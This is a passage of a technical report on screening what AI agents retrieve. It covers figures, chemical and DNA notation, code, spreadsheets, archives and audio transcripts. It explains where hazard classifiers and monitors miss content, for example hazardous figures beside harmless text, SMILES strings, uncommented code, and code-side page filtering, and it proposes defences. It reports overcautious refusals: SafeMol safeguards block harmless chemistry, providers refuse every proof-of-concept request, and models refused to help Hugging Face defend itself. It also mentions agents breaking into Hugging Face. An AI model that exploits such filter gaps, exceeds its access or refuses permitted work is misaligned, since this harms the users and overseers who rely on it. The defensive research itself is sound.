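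A filter's recall on hazardous technical figures is unknown unless someone has tested it on such figures outside these collections. A high score on weapons is no substitute for that test, because a guard can recognise a rifle by its shape but has to interpret a process diagram to identify what the process makes.

Anthropic reports that its classifiers blocked 72.3% of items on the Virology Capabilities Test, but this single figure doesn't separate image questions from text-only ones. Of the test's 279 questions, 172 include images. If the classifiers had blocked 95% of the text-only questions, they would have blocked about 58% of the image questions. They could just as well have blocked the same share of both.

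### Whether a figure is any use without its text

One could object that a filter's failure to check figures hardly matters, because a figure is useless without the text around it, and a text filter would catch that text. A photograph of two drops of liquid means little to someone who doesn't know what the brewer was testing. If the filter blocks the brewing manual because of its text, the reader model never receives its flow diagram either.

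A filter that blocks a whole document also withholds its figures, but a filter that only redacts passages may let them through. For example, a redacting filter might remove two paragraphs on mashing and boiling but deliver the flow diagram, which gives the same times and temperatures. A filter that redacts text should therefore also withhold the figures that illustrate that text.

Sometimes the text contains nothing for the filter to detect. A slide or a poster may have only a title, and a review article may discuss brewing in general terms while a diagram contains the working details. Suppose a filter meets 100 documents with a hazardous figure, and 80 of them also have hazardous text. With a recall of 0.95 on the text, it misses 4 of those 80 and all 20 of the others, so 24 hazardous figures get through, most of them in documents with harmless text. The split between 80 and 20 is invented,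 and there seems to be no published count of how often hazardous figures appear in documents with harmless text.

The reader model may also know the background already. A model that learned in training what the iodine test is for needs only the photograph to see what a good result looks like. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would have less background to add, and a figure on its own seldom states the answer as plainly as the passages in the paper's open-book test did. The objection is therefore probably stronger for a reader model with filtered training data than for an ordinary one, although *Deep Ignorance* didn't test figures.

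An image and its text can also be harmful only in combination, and *SingGuard* tests whether guards detect this. GuardReasoner-VL caught 92% of the harmful examples in an ordinary set of image-text pairs, but only 37% in a set of attacks that includes such combinations. SingGuard-8B fell from nearly 100% to 92%, while Llama Guard 4 caught about two-thirds of each set. In these tests the text is a request to a chatbot, and the attack set also includes other techniques. Still, GuardReasoner-VL's result is a reason not to assume that a guard that catches openly harmful combinations will also catch a plain diagram and caption that are harmful only together.

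### Describing the figure before classifying it

For this reason, a filter should score a figure together with its caption and the paragraphs that refer to it. A vision-language model can describe the figure, and the hazard classifier can then score that description along with the nearby text. For the flow diagram, the description would include what OCR loses, such as the liquid going back to the grain after straining. For the photograph, the description "one dark drop and one amber drop" means nothing by itself, but a caption about iodine and starch shows that the drops come from a brewing test.

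The prompt should tell the describing model to report every step, quantity and connection in a figure. If the model is asked only what the picture shows, it may answer "a diagram of an industrial process", which gives the classifier almost nothing to assess.

The describing model should also read figures at least as well as the reader model. Using the same model for both jobs narrows the gap, because it will often miss the same details as the reader that it missed when describing the figure for the filter. Some gap remains because a model can misread an image on one attempt and read it correctly on the next, as the three runs in *VIALS* show. Running the description twice and keeping the higher hazard score would catch some of those cases.

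## Chemical and biological notation

Chemists and biologists often write a substance as a line of characters instead of in words. Software extracts such a line from a web page as easily as any other text, but a classifier trained on prose may not recognize the substance. Aspirin can appear in a document in at least seven ways.

| Form | Aspirin | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday name | aspirin | Nothing about the structure |
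| Chemical name | acetylsalicylic acid | Part of the structure, for a chemist |
| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | The structure, in the naming rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) |
| CAS number | 50-78-2 | An arbitrary number in the Chemical Abstracts Service registry |
| SMILES | CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O | Every atom and bond except the hydrogens |
| InChI | InChI=1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8-5-3-2-4-7(8)9(11)12/h2-5H,1H3,(H,11,12) | The formula, then the links between atoms |
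| Drawn structure | A hexagon with two short branches | The same links, as a picture |

SMILES represents a molecule as a line of text that follows its bonds from atom to atom. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond and parentheses for a side branch, and a pair of matching digits shows where a ring closes. OCR can't recover the structure from a drawing of the molecule, because most of the structure is drawn as lines. The only letters in the usual drawing of aspirin are three Os and an OH.

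Biologists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters. DNA uses four letters (A, C, G and T), and proteins use 20, one for each kind of amino acid. The shorter of the two chains in human insulin is written GIVEQCCTSICSLYQLENYCN.

### Why training on prose may not be enough

A tokeniser trained mostly on prose may not split a SMILES string at chemically meaningful points. It can put a bracket and an atom in one token and cut a ring into several. SMILES strings are also short. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) reports a median of 28 tokens per string for 1,000 molecules, using the tokeniser of Qwen3, an openly available model. In a 1,000-token passage, one such string makes up less than 3% of the classifier's input. DNA has the opposite problem, since a gene can run to thousands of letters and fill a whole chunk with no prose around it.

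A substance can also have many valid spellings. A SMILES string can start at any atom, so OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O is aspirin too. In DNA, three letters code for one amino acid, and most amino acids have several three-letter codes. About 3 billion different DNA strings code for the short insulin chain above.

A model's internal representation of a molecule depends partly on the notation used. When Raja and colleagues compared the representations of the same molecules in nine notations, they clustered by notation. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) reports that even in a model built for chemistry, changing only a molecule's SMILES spelling shifts its representation. The boundary a classifier learned from English descriptions may therefore be misplaced for notation, much as it is for Japanese.

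The characters in a SMILES string record how atoms connect, and a substance's effects depend on that structure in ways that no single character shows. The molecules that give spearmint and caraway their different smells are mirror images. Their SMILES strings can differ by one @ sign, and neither string resembles the word "spearmint".

Most papers name their compounds in prose as well as in notation, so a text filter may need only the names. Notation matters most on pages that contain little else, such as database entries.

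### How well language models read molecules

Until recently, general models could barely read SMILES. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions, and tested models on it without tools. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got 50% to 57% right, while models that answer directly got 3% to 7%.

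*Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) tested GPT-5 on converting 9,201 molecules from one notation to another. It converted SMILES into an explicit list of atoms and bonds correctly 92.3% of the time, but into a systematic name only 43.5% of the time. GPT-5 evidently reads structures much better than it names them. Its reading ability is the concern for filters, because the reader model only has to understand the string.

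Most models still do poorly on harder chemistry questions. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 203 questions, mainly on organic chemistry. The models scored between 11.6% and 27.8%, and human experts scored 36.3%. A separate set of simple questions is more relevant to filtering. The models wrote the correct SMILES string for a common name between 29.4% and 56.6% of the time, but the reasoning models correctly answered about 90% of questions on a compound's properties. Hu and colleagues conclude that models generally know a compound's properties once they recognise it. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) tests that link directly by asking about the same drugs under their everyday names and as SMILES strings, and reports failures to connect the two.

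A filter usually uses a smaller model than the reader model and scores each passage in one pass without reasoning. The benchmarks allow a rough comparison.

| Test | Model closer to a reader model | Score | Model closer to a filter | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChemIQ, all questions | Reasoning models | 50–57% | Non-reasoning models | 3–7% |
| ChemIQ, counting carbon atoms | o3-mini | 70–92% | GPT-4o | 4% |
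| MolecularIQ, questions about structure | GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 47.5% | GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 27.2% |
| MolRepBench, counting hydrogen-bonding sites | GPT-5.4 mini | 81% | Qwen3-4B | 30% |

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) introduced MolecularIQ and tested 38 openly available models. Raja and colleagues introduced MolRepBench. GPT-4o is a large model, so its score on carbon atoms reflects a lack of reasoning more than a lack of size. A small classifier that answers in one pass lacks both size and reasoning.

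However, a hazard classifier only needs to connect a string with what the substance does, not count its carbon atoms, and a small model can learn some of those connections. Raja and colleagues asked models to match a SMILES string with a written description. A 14-billion-parameter general model got 27% right, and two chemistry models built from it got 72% and 80%. One of these chemistry models scored only 8.7% on MolecularIQ, the best result of any chemistry-tuned model there. Training therefore seems to teach recognition without much understanding of structure, which may be enough for substances that appeared in the training data but probably not for new ones.

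The same training made the chemistry models worse at other notations. Both scored close to zero when they had to write molecules as InChI or in a format that lists every atom. Even within SMILES, the ten best models on MolecularIQ all did worse when Bartmann and colleagues respelled the molecules. On one ChemIQ task, which asks for the shortest path between two atoms, o3-mini's score fell by about 40% when the strings no longer followed a standard order. That drop may exaggerate the problem, because in the standard order a model could often infer the answer from the atoms' positions in the string.

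A reader model that can run code doesn't have to interpret chemical structures unaided. Ordinary chemistry software computes every answer in MolecularIQ exactly, and Hu and colleagues note that, on their simple questions, search engines and such software are nearly perfect. An agent with these tools can use almost any structure that the filter misses.

All these benchmarks test molecules. They don't show how well either reader models or filters interpret DNA and protein strings.

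### What is known about hazard classifiers

No published study seems to measure a hazard classifier's recall on SMILES strings, CAS numbers, drawn structures or sequences. The available descriptions suggest that developers write their rules for prose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) prints the full instructions for a classifier of chemical-weapons content. Under these instructions, the classifier checks whether a conversation links toxic chemicals to hostile use or gives practical help with such use, and it exempts medical, industrial and academic purposes. To apply the instructions to a string of characters, the classifier would first have to identify the chemical that the string represents.

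Anthropic trained the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessors of those in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on synthetic examples that a language model wrote to fit a list of permitted and restricted activities. Anthropic varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, among other changes. That step could also rewrite some of the named compounds in other notations. The harmless examples would need the same rewriting, or the classifier could learn to treat notation itself as a sign of harm, as HaloGuard did with Chinese script.

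The closest thing to a hazard classifier for chemical structures is part of a chemistry assistant. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that accept a molecule's structure as well as text, and adds two small classifiers inside each model. One detects hazardous molecules, and the other detects when the user wants a practical procedure. It makes sense for a retrieval hazard filter to separate these questions too, since a safety leaflet and a laboratory protocol may concern the same compound.

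The main results of *SafeMol* describe the assistant's answers, so they don't show how many hazardous molecules the first classifier recognises. They do show that the safeguards made assistants refuse more ordinary, harmless chemistry tasks. One assistant's refusal rate on these tasks rose from zero to between 11% and 16%, and another's rose from under 1% to between 35% and 38%.

In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon tested the model on expert-written questions that require it to recognise a chemical from its drawn structure, assess its hazards and decide whether to answer. These questions test the model that answers, not a filter on retrieved documents.

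### From a string to a decision

A filter can handle notation without a language model. Suppose a developer wanted to find every retrieved document about aspirin, in whatever form.

1. **Detect.** Software scans the text for anything that looks like a registry number, a structure or a sequence, and image tools look for drawn molecules.
2. **Convert.** Chemistry software rewrites each structure in one standard form.
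3. **Look up.** The filter compares the standard form with a list and, if it finds a match, inserts the substance's name into the text.
4. **Classify.** The hazard classifier scores the passage with the name in place. Structures that match nothing on the list go to a specialised model.

#### Detection

Some notations are easy to spot. InChI strings begin with "InChI=". The last digit of a CAS number is a check digit, which can be calculated by multiplying the earlier digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding the results, and taking the last digit of the total. For aspirin (50-78-2), the total is 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 42, which ends in 2. About one in ten numbers that only look like CAS numbers, such as part numbers in a catalogue, also pass this check.

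SMILES and protein strings are harder to detect because ordinary words can also be valid strings. ICON in capitals is a valid SMILES string, and MALT is a valid stretch of protein. Requiring a minimum length removes most of these false matches but skips very small molecules, which a list of names and CAS numbers can cover.

OCR errors can easily corrupt notation in scanned documents. At a character error rate of 2%, OCR reads all 21 characters of aspirin's SMILES string correctly about 65% of the time. A classifier can often guess a misspelt word from the sentence around it, but a misread SMILES string may be invalid or may describe a different molecule. If a string looks like SMILES but is invalid, it is worth checking the page image.

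#### Conversion to a standard form

Researchers already convert notation when they grade benchmark answers. Hu and colleagues run every SMILES string through RDKit, a free chemistry program that converts all the valid spellings of a molecule to one standard form. Runcie and colleagues first turn systematic names into structures with another program, OPSIN. Everyday names and CAS numbers don't encode a structure, so the filter has to look them up in a database.

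No single standard for SMILES is widely accepted (*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, 2025), so the same program has to process both the list and the incoming text. PubChem, a large public database, now gives one SMILES string per compound (*ChEmREF*, 2025). But its string for aspirin, CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O, doesn't match RDKit's standard form, shown in the table above, when the two are compared as plain text.

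The developer also has to decide what counts as the same substance. Aspirin and its sodium salt have different strings, but a filter for aspirin should probably treat them alike.

The most useful standard form for DNA is usually the protein it encodes. Software translates the string from each of three possible starting points on both strands and compares the six results with known proteins. All 3 billion DNA sequences that encode the insulin chain translate to the same 21 letters.

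Conversion can help small models as well as lookups. On the hydrogen-bonding test in the table, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 30% to 79% when Raja and colleagues replaced SMILES with a format that lists every atom and bond, almost matching GPT-5.4 mini's score with SMILES. That format uses far more tokens, which matters if a page has hundreds of structures.

#### Lookup and specialised models

A filter can identify a hazardous substance by looking up its CAS number or standard SMILES string, much as emergency crews at a transport accident look up a four-digit UN number in a guidebook.

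Adding a compound's name helps the classifier because its rules are written in words. On Raja and colleagues' matching test, the systematic name was the best notation, or tied for best, for all 16 models. A database can also supply the common name and a short description of the compound's uses, so the classifier can judge a sentence about aspirin instead of a 21-character string. Where software can do the conversion, it is preferable to a language model, because GPT-5 produced the right systematic name less than half the time.

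Once the filter finds a hazardous string, it can withhold that line and deliver the rest of the paper, much as Rathi and Radford removed single medical tokens from training data.

If a structure is not on any list, a filter can fall back on a specialised model. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* found that its chemistry model gave more consistent predictions, with no loss of performance, after training on varied spellings of the same molecules. *MolReps* (2026) generates training questions about converting and standardising molecules in ten notations. A developer could use either method to train the model, but should still give it standardised strings.

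### Near relatives

An exact lookup finds aspirin but not salicylic acid, which lacks one small group of atoms. Chemists usually measure how alike two molecules are by breaking each into small structural features and comparing the sets:

similarity = shared features / (features in A + features in B − shared features)

The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number of distinct features across both, so it runs from 0 to 1. If one molecule has 24 features, the other has 18, and they share 14, their similarity is 14 / 28, or 0.5. A filter could flag any molecule above a set similarity to a listed compound. Bartmann and colleagues used 0.7 to group related molecules, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold to suit hazard filtering.

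Structural similarity is an unreliable guide to a compound's effects. People swallow aspirin for pain, but the closely related salicylic acid is mostly a skin treatment because it irritates the stomach. Other close relatives can differ much more, and compounds with quite different structures can act on the body in the same way. Lowering a filter's similarity threshold therefore catches more hazardous relatives but also many more harmless ones, and compounds that share a hazardous effect but not a similar structure escape at any threshold.

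Some regulatory lists cover whole families of chemicals, each defined by a common core with variable parts. Where a list gives such a definition, chemistry software can search for the core, which works better than searching by similarity.

DNA sequences also produce false matches. Ale yeast and baker's yeast belong to the same species, so a filter that looked for ale yeast genes would also flag research on bread. Short matches are even less informative, because any particular run of 10 DNA letters turns up by chance about once in a million letters, or about 12 times in the 12 million letters of the yeast genome. Companies that make DNA to order face similar false matches when they compare customers' orders with sequences of concern, but a filter would have to check the sequences in every genetics paper retrieved.

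### The mass of harmless strings

Hazardous structures are so rare that even a good specialised model would mostly flag harmless ones. If 10 in a million retrieved structures are hazardous, a model with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of only 0.1%. False positives also add up within a file, as they do across the pages of a scan. With a 1% rate, the model would almost certainly flag at least one compound in a list of 500 harmless ones, so blocking every document with a flag would cut off much of the chemical literature.

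Exact lookup makes far fewer mistakes about which substance is present, but most documents that mention a hazardous substance are harmless, such as safety sheets, regulations, pollution studies and medical guidance. A lookup match should therefore send a passage to the classifier rather than block it outright.

Models that judge hazard from the structure alone can also be wrong. When Raja and colleagues asked Ether0, a chemistry model, to write out an antifungal drug, it identified the drug as a chemical weapon and refused. A filter could have checked that structure against a database of approved medicines and known natural compounds before acting on the model's judgement. The filter has to check the hazard list first and use the database only for structures with no match there, because some medicines are hazardous in other uses.

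## Code, tables and data files

Unlike a SMILES string, which identifies a substance, a short program or a table of numbers can describe a whole procedure without naming anything in it, so a filter built for prose has very little to score.

### Why code gives a text filter little to work with

Suppose a home brewer automates the heating with a small program that loads a list called `plan` from a separate spreadsheet. Its central line might be `for t, m in plan: heat(t); wait(m)`, which heats the vessel to each temperature in the list and waits the stated number of minutes. The line doesn't mention beer and could also run a pottery kiln, but anyone with both files and the right equipment can brew.

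Comments and well-chosen names often reveal a program's purpose, but the program works just as well without them. A classifier trained on prose will probably rely on the comments and do much worse on code that has none.

What a program does can also depend on values that exist only while it runs. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a scan for security weaknesses in servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools. The scanner read the code without running it, and a sample of its results was checked by hand. Its precision was between 0.79 and 0.93 for weaknesses visible in the wording of the code, such as a program that accepts any version of another program it relies on. Precision fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 where the answer depended on what later happened to a value, such as whether a piece of text ends up as a command to the operating system.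 One person did all the checking, and a security weakness isn't the same as hazardous content, but a hazard classifier that only reads code can't see what happens to these values either.

### One proof of concept, two uses

In cybersecurity, the program itself can be the hazard. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides work on a software flaw into three stages. A security analysis explains the flaw. A proof of concept is an input or short program that shows the flaw is real, often by making the software crash. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve a goal, such as taking control of the machine.

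A defender needs a proof of concept to check whether their system has a flaw, decide how urgently to fix it and confirm that the fix works. An attacker can build an exploit from the same file. The two uses differ in whose computer the code runs on and whether the owner agreed, which the file doesn't show. Its label doesn't help much either, since public repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

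Some proofs of concept help an attacker far more than others. Three security experts rated the proof of concept for each of 430 flaws from 1 to 4. A proof of concept rated 1 only triggers the flaw, while one rated 4 achieves the attacker's goal or needs only trivial changes to do so. Saebo and colleagues then had two openly available models try to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept in their workspace. The table gives the number of successful exploits for flaws whose proofs of concept received the two highest ratings.

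| Rating | Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with | MiMo V2.6 Pro, without | MiMo V2.6 Pro, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (strong, reusable capability) | 24 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 (achieves the goal) | 27 | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

On nine of the tasks rated 1, neither model produced a working exploit even with the proof of concept. With numbers this small, the rise from 14 to 17 could be chance. But the test closely resembles the situation of an agent that has just downloaded a proof of concept, so the result is fairly direct evidence that retrieved code can make an attack easier.

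Pairs of experts gave a file the same rating 52.5% of the time, and they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether it belonged in the lower or upper half of the scale. A filter's measured precision and recall on such files will therefore depend partly on whose labels the developer uses.

### How well classifiers recognise attack code

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it added a cybersecurity version of the two-tier monitor from ChatGPT agent. On deliberately hard cases, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on users' prompts. On the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%, so about three out of four flagged responses were not in the risky categories. The biology monitor was more precise on its own hard cases, though the test sets differ. Risky content is plausibly harder to identify in cybersecurity, where so much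 legitimate work resembles an attack. The cybersecurity monitor also covers tool calls, but OpenAI gives no separate score for them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the errors of classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were Gemini models with written instructions, and others were probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless security requests in the test include questions about past breaches and requests to review code for flaws. The last column covers attack requests that the team placed among whole software repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

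| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attack requests missed | Attack requests among long code missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
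| Probe that scores short stretches | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

All five classifiers flag harmless security requests roughly 10 to 50 times as often as ordinary coding requests. If one in 100 security documents were hazardous and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same error rates on documents as on requests, about 6% of the security documents it flagged would be hazardous.

The simple probe fails on long code because it averages its scores over the whole input. If a 100-token request scores 1 and the 900,000 tokens around it score 0, the average is about 0.0001. The better probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. But the longer the input, the more chances harmless code has to score highly. One variant caught every attack request within long code but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

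A filter faces much the same problem when an agent retrieves a software repository, since one hazardous file may be among thousands of harmless ones. The problem may even be harder here, because a hazardous program blends in with the surrounding code more than a written request does. Scoring each file separately would at least keep the harmless files from diluting the score of a hazardous one.

#### Malware detectors

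Malware detectors check whether code would harm the person who runs it. A retrieval hazard filter must also check whether the code would help that person harm others, but malware detection still shows which kinds of code are hard to judge.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports how well language models recognise particular behaviours in Python packages. For hidden code execution, precision was 0.92 and recall was 0.66. For reverse shells, which are connections that let an outsider control a computer, precision was 0.31 and recall was 0.70. Recall was only 0.03 for code that chooses which module to load while it is running. This fits the difficulty models have with values that exist only while code is running.

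Harmless tools that behave like malware cause many of the false positives in malware scans. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a scan of 7.3 million files on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that found 564 confirmed malicious repositories. The scan's false positives came mainly from legitimate programs such as remote administration tools, which let an IT department control staff computers from a distance.

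Filters can also wrongly flag harmless documents that discuss attacks. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a detector for malicious instruction files that coding agents load. The detector caught 77% of the malicious files and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Detectors that matched security vocabulary in the same files wrongly flagged many harmless manuals. A keyword list for exploit code would likewise tend to flag articles about security and miss exploits without comments.

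Few general guard models are suitable for detecting malicious code. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 on such code because it was the only suitable guard the paper identified that was openly available. The model's categories include malware.

### Matching the filter to the user's access

Developers increasingly allow cybersecurity work for some users and not for others. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra with its default safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

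A filter on retrieved code has to follow the same distinction as the limit on writing exploits. If the filter is looser than that limit, an agent may download a proof of concept that the model would not write for that user. If it blocks every proof of concept, vetted defenders lose files they are entitled to use.

Current safeguards on requests err towards blocking. Of the seven proprietary models that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 in the lower half of the risk scale. The providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the proprietary models' refusals. Such refusals can hurt defenders during an attack. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, leading models refused to help with the defence, and Hugging Face switched to openly available ones.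 An equally strict retrieval filter would stop defenders from reading a published proof of concept for a flaw in their own software.

### A brewing schedule in a spreadsheet

The spreadsheet that the brewing program loads might contain nothing but this:

| Step | T | Min |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52 | 15 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 |
| 3 | 76 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 19 | 20160 |

A brewer reading the spreadsheet would recognise three stages of mashing, an hour's boil and two weeks of fermentation. A classifier trained on prose would recognise the words in an article explaining that the crushed grain has to stay at 66°C for an hour so that its starch turns into sugar, but the spreadsheet contains only "Step T Min 1 52 15 2 66 60" and so on.

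The reader model has much more context than the filter, including the user's question about brewing and probably the page that linked to the file. If it can run code, it can also load the spreadsheet and calculate with the exact numbers instead of reading a long table cell by cell.

A guard's scores on chat prompts are an especially poor guide to how well it screens spreadsheets, because it can do well on sentences without identifying what a column of numbers measures.

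Spreadsheets also have features that a simple conversion to text can lose:

- **Several sheets.** Saving a workbook as comma-separated text usually keeps only one sheet. The sheet that explains the columns, or the one with the schedule, may disappear.
- **Formulas.** The cell for step 3 might contain a formula that adds 10 to the cell above it. Depending on its settings, the conversion software returns either the formula or the stored result, 76.
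- **Long tables.** If the filter cuts a sheet of 5,000 rows into chunks, only the first chunk contains the column headings. The filter should repeat the headings at the top of each chunk.

Searching a table for particular numbers is a poor substitute for understanding it. A heating schedule converted to Fahrenheit and seconds has almost no numbers in common with the original, and many harmless tables for bread, pottery or steel also list temperatures and times.

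Scoring a table together with its file name, sheet names, link text and the page it came from should work better than scoring it alone. A language model can first put the table into words, as it can with a figure. A description such as "Five heating steps, the last lasting two weeks at 19 degrees" is still ambiguous, but much less so beside a page titled "Recipes from our autumn meeting". The filter should also score a program together with any data file it loads, since neither may mean much alone.

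### Supplementary files and archives

Scientific papers often have detailed methods, raw data and programs in supplementary files, which the article's web page only links to. A filter that checks only the page receives the names of these files but not their contents. If the agent then downloads an archive (a single file containing many others) and opens it with its own tools, the filter has scored almost nothing that the reader model will use.

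To cover such files, the filter has to do more than extract the text of a page:

1. Download the file to a holding area that the reader model can't reach.
2. Unpack the archive, including any archives inside it.
3. Identify each file from its contents, because the ending of its name may be wrong.
4. Convert every sheet, document and image into a form that the classifier can score, and put sequence and structure files through the conversion described for notation.
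5. Score each file alone and with related files, then release only the files that pass.

Many office documents are archives. A modern Word file, for example, can contain images, comments and an embedded spreadsheet, so a filter that extracts only the main text may miss the rest.

The filter can't read encrypted archives, and it needs a size limit because a small archive can unpack into an enormous amount of data. It should treat any file it can't read or that exceeds the limit as unscored and hold it back, just as it should with a scan that has no text layer. This will block some harmless data, particularly large datasets in unusual scientific formats, so a developer may want to let trusted users request a file's release.

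### Screening pages before the model's code runs

When a model simply browses, a developer can check all the text it retrieves as that text enters its context, which is what the model works from while answering. A model that runs code can process a page without first reading all of it. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes this change to its web search and fetch tools. Since February 2026, Claude can write and run code that sorts through fetched pages, so that only the selected text enters its context. The "filtering" in the title means removing irrelevant text, not hazards.

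Suppose a model writes a program that extracts the temperatures from one recipe on a 10,000-word page of brewing recipes, and the program prints "52, 66, 76, 100, 19". A classifier that checked the whole page would probably recognise brewing, but one that checks only what enters the context would get just five numbers. The model can still interpret them because it has the user's question and wrote the program.

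Processing can also help the classifier. If the program keeps only the paragraph with brewing instructions from a long history of an abbey, the classifier scores that paragraph without the harmless text around it. A filter that scores both the fetched page and the program's output, and acts on the higher score, would cover both cases. The essential step is to score the page before the program can read it, even though that means scoring text the model would have discarded.

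Developers have good reason to keep this kind of processing. Across two tests of web research, Anthropic found that it improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The announcement doesn't discuss hazard screening, so it is unclear whether Anthropic already screens pages as it fetches them.

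Saved files create a further gap, because blocking an agent's answer doesn't delete them. In 12 of the tests by Saebo and colleagues, the attempt ended in a refusal but left a working proof of concept or exploit in the agent's workspace. The models had written these files themselves, but a downloaded file could remain in the same way. The filter therefore has to check files before they reach the workspace, and if it blocks late, it should also delete whatever the agent has already saved there.

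When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it limited the network access of the terminal, where the agent runs code, to downloading images and certain datasets, such as commonly used official government ones, along with associated information. OpenAI introduced the limit as a defence against prompt injection and said it might revisit it. Such a limit also reduces the number of files that a hazard filter has to interpret. For example, it keeps an archive from an unknown website out of the terminal, whether or not a classifier could interpret the archive.

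The limit covers only the terminal, so the agent could still open web pages in its browsers and reach files through connections to services such as Google Drive. The limit also exempts images, which a text filter can't read. A scientist who wants the agent to analyse a paper's supplementary data may find that the terminal can't download it. A developer could relax the rule by letting the terminal fetch files directly from approved sources and sending all others through the holding area first.

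## Recorded lectures, audio and video

A recorded lecture can reach a reader model in three ways. The simplest is a published transcript, which the filter can score like any other text. If there is no transcript, speech recognition software can produce one. Some models also accept the recording itself, as audio and frames (still images from the video).

Models that accept both sound and video are now common. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tests nine of them, seven commercial and two openly available, on transcribing 297 long videos in six languages. Much less is publicly known about which search and research tools pass recordings to such models. OpenAI's 2025 description of its research agent lists text, images and PDFs but not recordings. An agent that can run code might still download a lecture and run transcription software on it. A developer therefore has to check whether each tool returns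 a link, a transcript or the recording.

If the reader model receives only a transcript and the filter scores that same transcript, most of what the transcript leaves out is missing for both. If the reader model receives the recording, the filter should make and score its own transcript as well as any published one, which may be abridged or come from an old speech recogniser.

### What speech recognition gets wrong

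The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation systems and reports that Gemini's word error rate was 6.9% in quiet English and 10.7% across ten other languages. Over half of the English errors were extra words, which do little harm to filtering. The rate for wrong and missing words alone was 3.2% in English and 9.8% in the other languages, about three times as high.

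#### Technical terms

Speech recognisers make far more errors on specialised words, which matter most to a hazard filter. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues (2025), in *Do Slides Help?*, ran Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on two sets of five talks from a computational linguistics conference. Its word error rates were 8.8% and 13.5% overall, but it missed or garbled 24.6% and 45.7% of the specialised words. In one example, a recogniser turned "Kinyarwanda", the main language of Rwanda, into "Kenya Rwandan".

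Speakers repeat their main terms, which helps a filter that works from a transcript. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded researchers discussing papers and tested how well the smallest version of Whisper recognised a list of technical terms. The average error rate per term was 45.8%, but Whisper got only 35 of the 117 appearances wrong (30%), so terms that came up often must have been recognised better, on average, than rare ones.

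A reader model may understand a word that a transcript misspells. *$S^3$-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on 1,980 science questions spoken in a synthetic voice. Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, the best of them at recognising speech, got 33.9% of the technical terms wrong when it transcribed the questions, but 93.8% of its open-ended answers used the right key words.

Liu and colleagues also gave Whisper's transcripts, without the audio, to a text-only language model with 8 billion parameters. Although the transcripts had 44.4% of the terms wrong, the model's answers used the right key words 94.9% of the time. A classifier built on a language model may therefore recognize hazardous content in a garbled transcript that a keyword list would miss, as with OCR errors. A cascade should send every transcript to its second stage, whatever the keyword list finds.

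Transcripts can also get spoken abbreviations and formulas wrong. A lecturer may say "IPA" (India pale ale) and the transcript may read "i p a". Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash got 31.2% of abbreviations wrong, or 18.6% when the scoring ignored capitals and spaces. A filter can recover that difference by ignoring capitals and spaces too.

#### Accents and languages

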